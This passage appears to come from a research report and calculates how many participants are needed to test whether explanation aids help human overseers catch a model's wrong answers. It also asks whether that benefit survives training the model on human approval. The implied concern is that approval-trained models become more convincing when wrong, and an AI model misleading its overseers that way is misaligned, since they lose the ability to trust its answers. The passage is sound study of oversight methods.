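If each person judges m wrong answers and those judgements have a correlation of r, the researchers must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten wrong answers per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. That makes 1,044 judgements, or about 105 people, in each group.

| Wrong answers judged by each person | People needed per group |
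|---|---|
| 2 | 224 |
| 4 | 150 |
| 10 | 105 |
| 20 | 90 |

Having each person judge more answers soon stops helping, and the experiment needs at least 75 people per group no matter how many answers each person judges. Most of the experiments on highlights, steps and concepts had fewer people per group, fewer wrong answers per person, or both.

Even with 105 people per group, the experiment might not show whether overseers had become better at telling wrong answers from right ones. Each person would also judge 40 right answers, which is enough to notice a rise in false alarms from 10% to about 16%. But if false alarms stayed at 10%, the rise in detection would increase d′ by only 0.26, and the experiment would have less than a 50% chance of confirming that increase. A reliable test of d′ would need roughly 250 people per group under the same assumptions. Fewer would be enough if the people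 who flag more wrong answers also flag more right ones, because some of the variation would cancel out.

The researchers should also test whether any benefit persists after the model is trained on human approval. Half of each group would see the model's answers and explanations from before this training, and the other half would see those from after it. Detecting a 10-point benefit that disappears after training would require about 210 people in each of the four resulting groups.

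At three minutes per answer, 50 answers take two and a half hours. The basic comparison would need about 525 hours of participants' time, and the version with approval training would need about 2,100. Wen and colleagues used 150 hours for their entire human study.
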